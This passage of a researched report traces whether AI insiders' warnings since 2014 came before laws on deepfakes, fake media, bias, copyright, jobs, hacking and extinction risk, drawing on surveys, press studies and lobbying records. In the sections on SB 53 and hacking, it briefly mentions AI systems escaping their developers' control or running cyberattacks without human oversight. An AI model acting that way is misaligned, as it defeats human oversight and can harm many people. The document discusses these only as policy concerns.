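UCL's respondents answered in the summer of 2024, before coding agents could reliably do long tasks and before agents had broken into anyone's computers, so their low figure for security, 1.2%, may well be out of date.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They most often raised the concentration of power and the prospect of rapid progress out of public view. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than people at the leading laboratories. Because the interviews were about this subject, they do not show that 80% of researchers would have raised it unprompted.

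The best evidence on how opinions change comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from industry, academia and elsewhere. Wording has been a problem in this survey too. The institute revised its first report after a reader found an error in how it had presented one of the questions, according to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

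In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Agents had improved greatly in those nine months, yet about three-quarters of participants changed their answer by no more than one point. Because the question was about the size of AI's effects, the higher averages don't necessarily mean that participants expected worse effects.

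Weeks later the panel answered questions about harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Experts therefore disagree about risk partly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

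Nobody seems to have asked the same population of researchers the same open question about their worries before and after a major release. AI Impacts ran surveys before and after ChatGPT, but asked mostly about probabilities and dates. UCL asked an open question, but only once, after ChatGPT. Repeating UCL's question now, with the same categories, would show whether agents have made researchers worry more about security or loss of control. It would not show what worried them most before chat assistants, because later events would have affected their memories of 2022.

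## Whether the worries came before the laws

By the end of 2026, governments had passed or drafted laws on most of the harms that technologists had named since 2014. On extinction, roughly speaking, insiders gave the warnings and lawmakers eventually listened, but on several other problems the push for laws came mostly from victims, reporters and regulators.

### Three tests

A worry anticipated a law if it meets three conditions:

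1. Insiders stated it in public before lawmakers, regulators, reporters or campaigners took it up.
2. The law addresses the same harm.
3. A document or a person links the insiders to the law.

The third condition matters because coming first does not prove influence. The University College London survey sorted AI researchers' greatest worries into more than 40 categories, so almost any AI law will match something a researcher once said. Suppose insiders name 50 harms, and lawmakers who have never heard of these insiders later pass laws on ten of the same harms. The insiders came first in all ten cases but did not influence any of the laws. Both groups may also be reacting to the same event. A senator who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 could have started worrying about it without reading any open letter.

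The answer can also depend on which date is used for a law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and some of its main rules will not apply until December 2027. The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4, but lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations. Warnings from 2023 therefore came too late to affect the draft but could still have affected the final text.

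| Worry | Early statement by insiders | Laws and declarations | Insiders first? | Same harm? | Link to insiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Forum members, winter of 2017–18 | Virginia, 2019; Take It Down Act, 2025; EU ban on "nudifier" tools, December 2026 | Not clearly | Yes | No, to victims |
| Fake text and media | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | China, 2020, 2023 and 2025; EU, August and December 2026 | Probably | Partly | None clear |
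| Unfair automated decisions | AI researchers, 2010s | France, 1978; EU AI Act, drafted 2021, main rules due December 2027 | No | Yes | Yes, an EU expert group |
| Training data and copyright | Programmers, 2021 | EU directive, 2019; AI Act duties, August 2025 | No | Partly | Mostly to artists and writers |
| Job loss | Norbert Wiener, 1949 | New York layoff notices, 2025 | Yes | Barely | None clear |
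| Extinction and loss of control | I. J. Good, 1965 | Bletchley Declaration, 2023; California's SB 53, in force January 2026 | Yes | Mostly | Yes, strong |
| AI-aided hacking | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | US executive order, 2023, revoked 2025; SB 53 | Unclear | Partly | Weak |

Extinction comes closest to meeting all three conditions, although it was the most speculative worry on the list.

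### Sexual deepfakes

Programmers wrote the face-swapping software, and some members of r/deepfakes objected to sexual videos made without consent. But the public learned about the problem from a reporter. Samantha Cole recalls in VICE that she and her editors tracked down the user "deepfakes" and published the first in-depth article in December 2017. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher she interviewed, warned more about forgery in general than about the women in the videos. He wanted everyone to know how easy it was to fake images and video.

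In January 2019, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* reported that people making these videos were using photos from the web to target ordinary women as well as celebrities. Virginia passed the first state law on the subject that March. From July, anyone in Virginia who distributed a "falsely created" explicit image without consent faced up to a year in jail and a $2,500 fine, according to the Daily Journal (2020).

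Virginia could act quickly because it only had to extend an existing law against "revenge porn". Victims and law professors had campaigned for such laws before deepfakes existed. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) notes that most states already had similar laws, which legislators have been amending to cover AI. In 2024, 22 states passed 29 laws on explicit deepfakes.

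Lawmakers responded just as quickly to political deepfakes, even though these were much rarer than sexual ones. LexisNexis reports that in June 2019 Texas made it a crime to create or distribute a deepfake within 30 days of an election to harm a candidate or influence the result. California passed one law on sexual deepfakes and another on political ones that October.

The federal Take It Down Act began with the cases of two teenagers. On 2 October 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, woke to messages from a friend about fake nude pictures of her. Within a day, pictures of nine girls were going round her school, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, discovered similar pictures of herself that month. Chow (2025) reports in *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* that social media companies and school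 boards did little for either girl. Berry's mother contacted Senator Ted Cruz, whose staff drafted the bill. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

That day, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Cruz credited Berry, Mani, Breeze Liu and Brandon Guffey, "whose relentless advocacy made this law possible". Liu had founded a start-up that looks for such images, but only after becoming a victim herself. Politicians have their own reasons for choosing whom to thank, but Chow's account of how the bill began also points to victims rather than AI researchers.

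The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request or risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the law. Shortly before enforcement started, the agency's chairman sent letters to companies including Reddit, where the practice began.

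Twelve civil-society groups had warned the Senate that the law could suppress lawful speech, since people might falsely report images they wanted gone. Others doubted that the agency, which the Trump administration had weakened, could keep up with complaints. Ding and Suresh argue that removal laws in general still leave victims to find and report each picture while the tools keep producing more.

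Newer laws target the tools. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban became law about six months after the Grok scandal, though the timing doesn't prove that Grok caused it. Minnesota also banned "nudification" technology, and Grok's maker, xAI, sued to block the law in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for xAI but thinks the Minnesota law is much too broad and probably unconstitutional. Bans on tools also do little about open-source code already in circulation, as the face-swapping volunteers pointed out.

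### Extinction and loss of control

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, wrote in 1965 that the first machine much cleverer than people would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could control it. The idea got little organised attention until 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded an institute in the United States to work on it. Nick Bostrom founded another at Oxford in 2005, and Yudkowsky started the online forum LessWrong in 2009.

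Worries from these forums and institutes reached government in large part through people with money or connections. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and found them convincing. He helped found a research centre at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and gave money to both. The institute organised the pause letter in March 2023.

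Two months later Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In June Sunak's government put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned about "God-like AI", in charge of a new taskforce on advanced models. Hogarth's advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had written on LessWrong for years. The taskforce presented its work at Britain's summit at Bletchley Park that November.

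The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". AI-risk researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. EU lawmakers repeated the second phrase word for word in the introductory text of the AI Act. Few ideas can be traced so clearly from a forum into law. However, the declaration does not mention extinction and is not legally binding.

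The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction, co-sponsored a California bill through its lobbying arm. The bill, SB 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill also by Wiener.

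SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing staff who warn of such risks, which is close to what the 13 current and former laboratory employees asked for in 2024. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This includes incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control. The threshold is far below extinction, so the law addresses the same kind of failure on a smaller scale.

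Members of Congress have proposed going further. By 4 December 2026 there were three major proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

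The people and phrases show how the argument reached governments, but governments might have taken up the subject without them. ChatGPT had already drawn politicians' attention to AI, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. Political support was also easy to lose. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, and in February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. The case for extinction risk was no weaker than before, so politicians' own priorities mattered a great deal.

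### Labels, copyright and hacking

Chinese rules on fake media are older than most Western ones. Since January 2020, online video and audio services have had to label content faked with AI. Broader rules, issued days before ChatGPT's release, took effect in January 2023. A third set took effect on 1 September 2025. According to Inside Privacy (2025), it requires one label that users can see and another hidden in the file's data. Caixin Global (2025) reports that companies including DeepSeek and the video app Douyin added watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools to comply.

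Insiders had warned about fake media before all three sets of rules, but no clear evidence links their warnings to the Chinese rules. The first article of the latest rules, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, cites China's Cybersecurity Law and earlier regulations as its basis. A spokesperson quoted by China Daily (2025) said the aim was to standardise labels, and the newspaper mentioned misinformation. The Chinese government also had its own reasons to control what people post, whether or not it was machine-written.

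In the EU, companies must mark AI-made text, pictures, audio and video so that software can recognise it. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Marking helps against accidental deception but does much less against fake grassroots campaigns, the misuse that worried Eric Zelikman in 2019. Someone faking public support can run an open model without the marking or rewrite the text to remove it.

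With copyright, a law came before the main dispute. In 2019 the EU allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for data mining, unless the owner had objected in advance. That was two years before Copilot, and the law broadly favoured the companies that programmers later complained about. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those objections and to publish a summary of their training data. Programmers had asked for credit, which neither law requires. Artists and writers pressed harder than programmers for the new duties. In April 2023, 42 German associations representing more than 140,000 creators called for stronger rules on AI.

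Governments saw the potential of automated hacking early. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which programs found and repaired software flaws without human help. Hacking was already a crime in most countries, whatever tools the hacker used. Biden's 2023 order also required companies to report on models that could help people break into computers, but it lasted only 15 months. SB 53 counts a large cyberattack carried out by an AI system without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk, so the law now covers some of that worry.

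### Problems that outsiders raised first

Unfair automated decisions are the clearest case. In 1978 France barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of them. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that a London medical school had used a program that marked down women and applicants with non-European names. The program had copied the pattern of the school's earlier decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used in American courts was biased against Black defendants, which started a large debate among computer scientists about how to measure fairness.

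Insiders still helped write the EU's rules. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 expert advisers, including academics and company staff, and the final AI Act cites their ethical principles. The Commission's *AI Act* gives hiring and applications for public benefits as examples of decisions that can disadvantage people without their knowing why.

The most detailed rules on the worry with the longest legal history have not yet taken effect. The rules for AI in hiring, education and credit were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices will follow in August 2028. Raposo (2026) had criticised the AI Act for overregulation, but in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* thought the amendment did little more than give Brussels extra time.

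A reporter was ahead of lawmakers on face recognition too. In January 2020 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times revealed that the company Clearview AI had collected billions of photos from the web so that police could identify strangers. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet.

Parents led the campaign over chatbots and teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A year later California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and it took effect in January 2026. The earlier posts about companionship on r/ChatGPT came mostly from ordinary users, many of whom liked it.

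### Common worries that produced little law

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, a year before the 2015 letter on the subject, but by the end of 2025 they had not agreed on a binding treaty. The countries best able to build these weapons have the least reason to give them up.

Job loss is an even older worry. In 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose work on control systems influenced early AI, warned the head of the American car workers' union that automated factories could cause mass unemployment. There are still few laws specifically about jobs lost to AI. In March 2025 New York began asking employers who announce large layoffs whether automation was a reason. This may produce useful figures, but it does not protect jobs.

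The cost of the remedy probably explains much of the difference. SB 53 requires paperwork from a few rich companies, and the Take It Down Act requires platforms to delete pictures that almost nobody defends. Compensating or retraining millions of workers would take a lot of public money, and it is often hard to prove that AI caused a particular layoff.

### Insiders and the press

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) uses 5,846 English-language articles from 18 popular news sites, published from six months before ChatGPT's release to six months after. A program labelled the situation that each sentence about AI described. For example, it labelled "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" as a warning, with artists as the speakers.

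The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold (the study's abstract says tenfold). The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, but later articles also mentioned AI about a third more often, which gave each more chances to include such a label. The share of all labels that were about danger is a fairer comparison, and it rose from 1.76% to 2.19%. Danger therefore became more prominent but was a small part of the coverage in both periods.

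Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 200 danger-related sentences from before ChatGPT and 200 from after it. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other reader's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud, while sentences about vague or general threats roughly doubled.

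The press therefore reported dangers from AI before ChatGPT, and earlier studies had found coverage of bias, lost jobs and loss of control. Insiders discussed extinction long before most newspapers did, but they had no such lead on more immediate harms. The pause letter appeared during the later period, so some of the new warnings in the press were probably reports of what insiders had said. The study found that warnings became three times as common, but it did not separate insiders from other speakers.

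*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion articles in Swedish newspapers that were really about AI, published up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. Of the 74, the researchers classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, such as biased face recognition, and 11 as mainly about long-term or existential risks. The other 32 had no central argument about risk.

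No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. The 11 articles on it came mostly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, so the people who build AI and the people who publicly warn about its distant future can be quite different groups, even within universities. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, and with so few articles, one prolific writer can make a small debate look much bigger.

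The European Commission had proposed the AI Act two and a half years before the study ended, so Swedish politicians' silence in the opinion pages does not show that lawmakers were inactive. Opinion articles are a good record of who wanted to persuade the public, but most of the work on the Act happened in committees.

### What local officials thought

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that asked elected officials in American counties, cities and townships the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The first survey, in spring 2022, had 524 respondents, and the second, about a year later, had 504.

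| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI should be regulated, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

A majority of these officials already wanted regulation six months before ChatGPT's release, when most people had never used a chat assistant. Their support then rose sharply, mostly among Republicans. The second survey took place just after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement, so researchers cannot use it to separate the effect of insiders' warnings from those of news coverage and ChatGPT use. The officials' main concerns differed from those in the two letters. Across both years, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation.

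Of the officials, 48% thought AI would reduce employment in their community, and 17% thought it would increase it. About three-quarters thought retraining would be beneficial, but 58% opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. So even officials who worried about jobs often rejected one of the most expensive remedies.

Local officials do not write federal law, and 52% said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. But as their support rose, so did the number of AI-related bills in Congress, from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to counts cited by Hatz and colleagues. State legislators introduced 191 bills in 2023 and passed only 14, so the number of bills is a measure of lawmakers' interest rather than of changes in the law.

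### How companies influence laws

AI companies also influence laws, sometimes in ways that conflict with the worries their insiders express in public. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should consider licensing powerful models. The next month Time reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves, and the text the European Parliament later approved did not classify them as inherently high-risk. A company can sincerely want some regulation and still oppose a rule that would cost it money, but Altman's testimony gave an incomplete picture of what OpenAI wanted.

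More than 40 European companies asked the EU in July 2025 to delay the AI Act's main rules by two years. A year later the EU delayed the rules for hiring, education and credit by 16 months. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The companies asked first and got much of what they wanted, but that doesn't prove they influenced the decision, any more than the same timing would for worried researchers. According to White & Case, another reason for the delay was that many of the technical standards companies need in order to comply were still unfinished.

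Companies can also influence a bill when its sponsors leave something out to avoid a fight with them. Cruz's staff persuaded Meta and Snapchat to support the Take It Down Act, which gave victims a quick way to have pictures removed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, told Chow that one of the main reasons was that it did not touch Section 230, the law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

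Laws now also affect what insiders say about risk. Before 2026, companies in California could choose whether to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, but SB 53 now requires them from every large developer. As with the compulsory NeurIPS impact statements of 2020, it will be harder to tell whether an assessment reflects real worry or was written because it was required.
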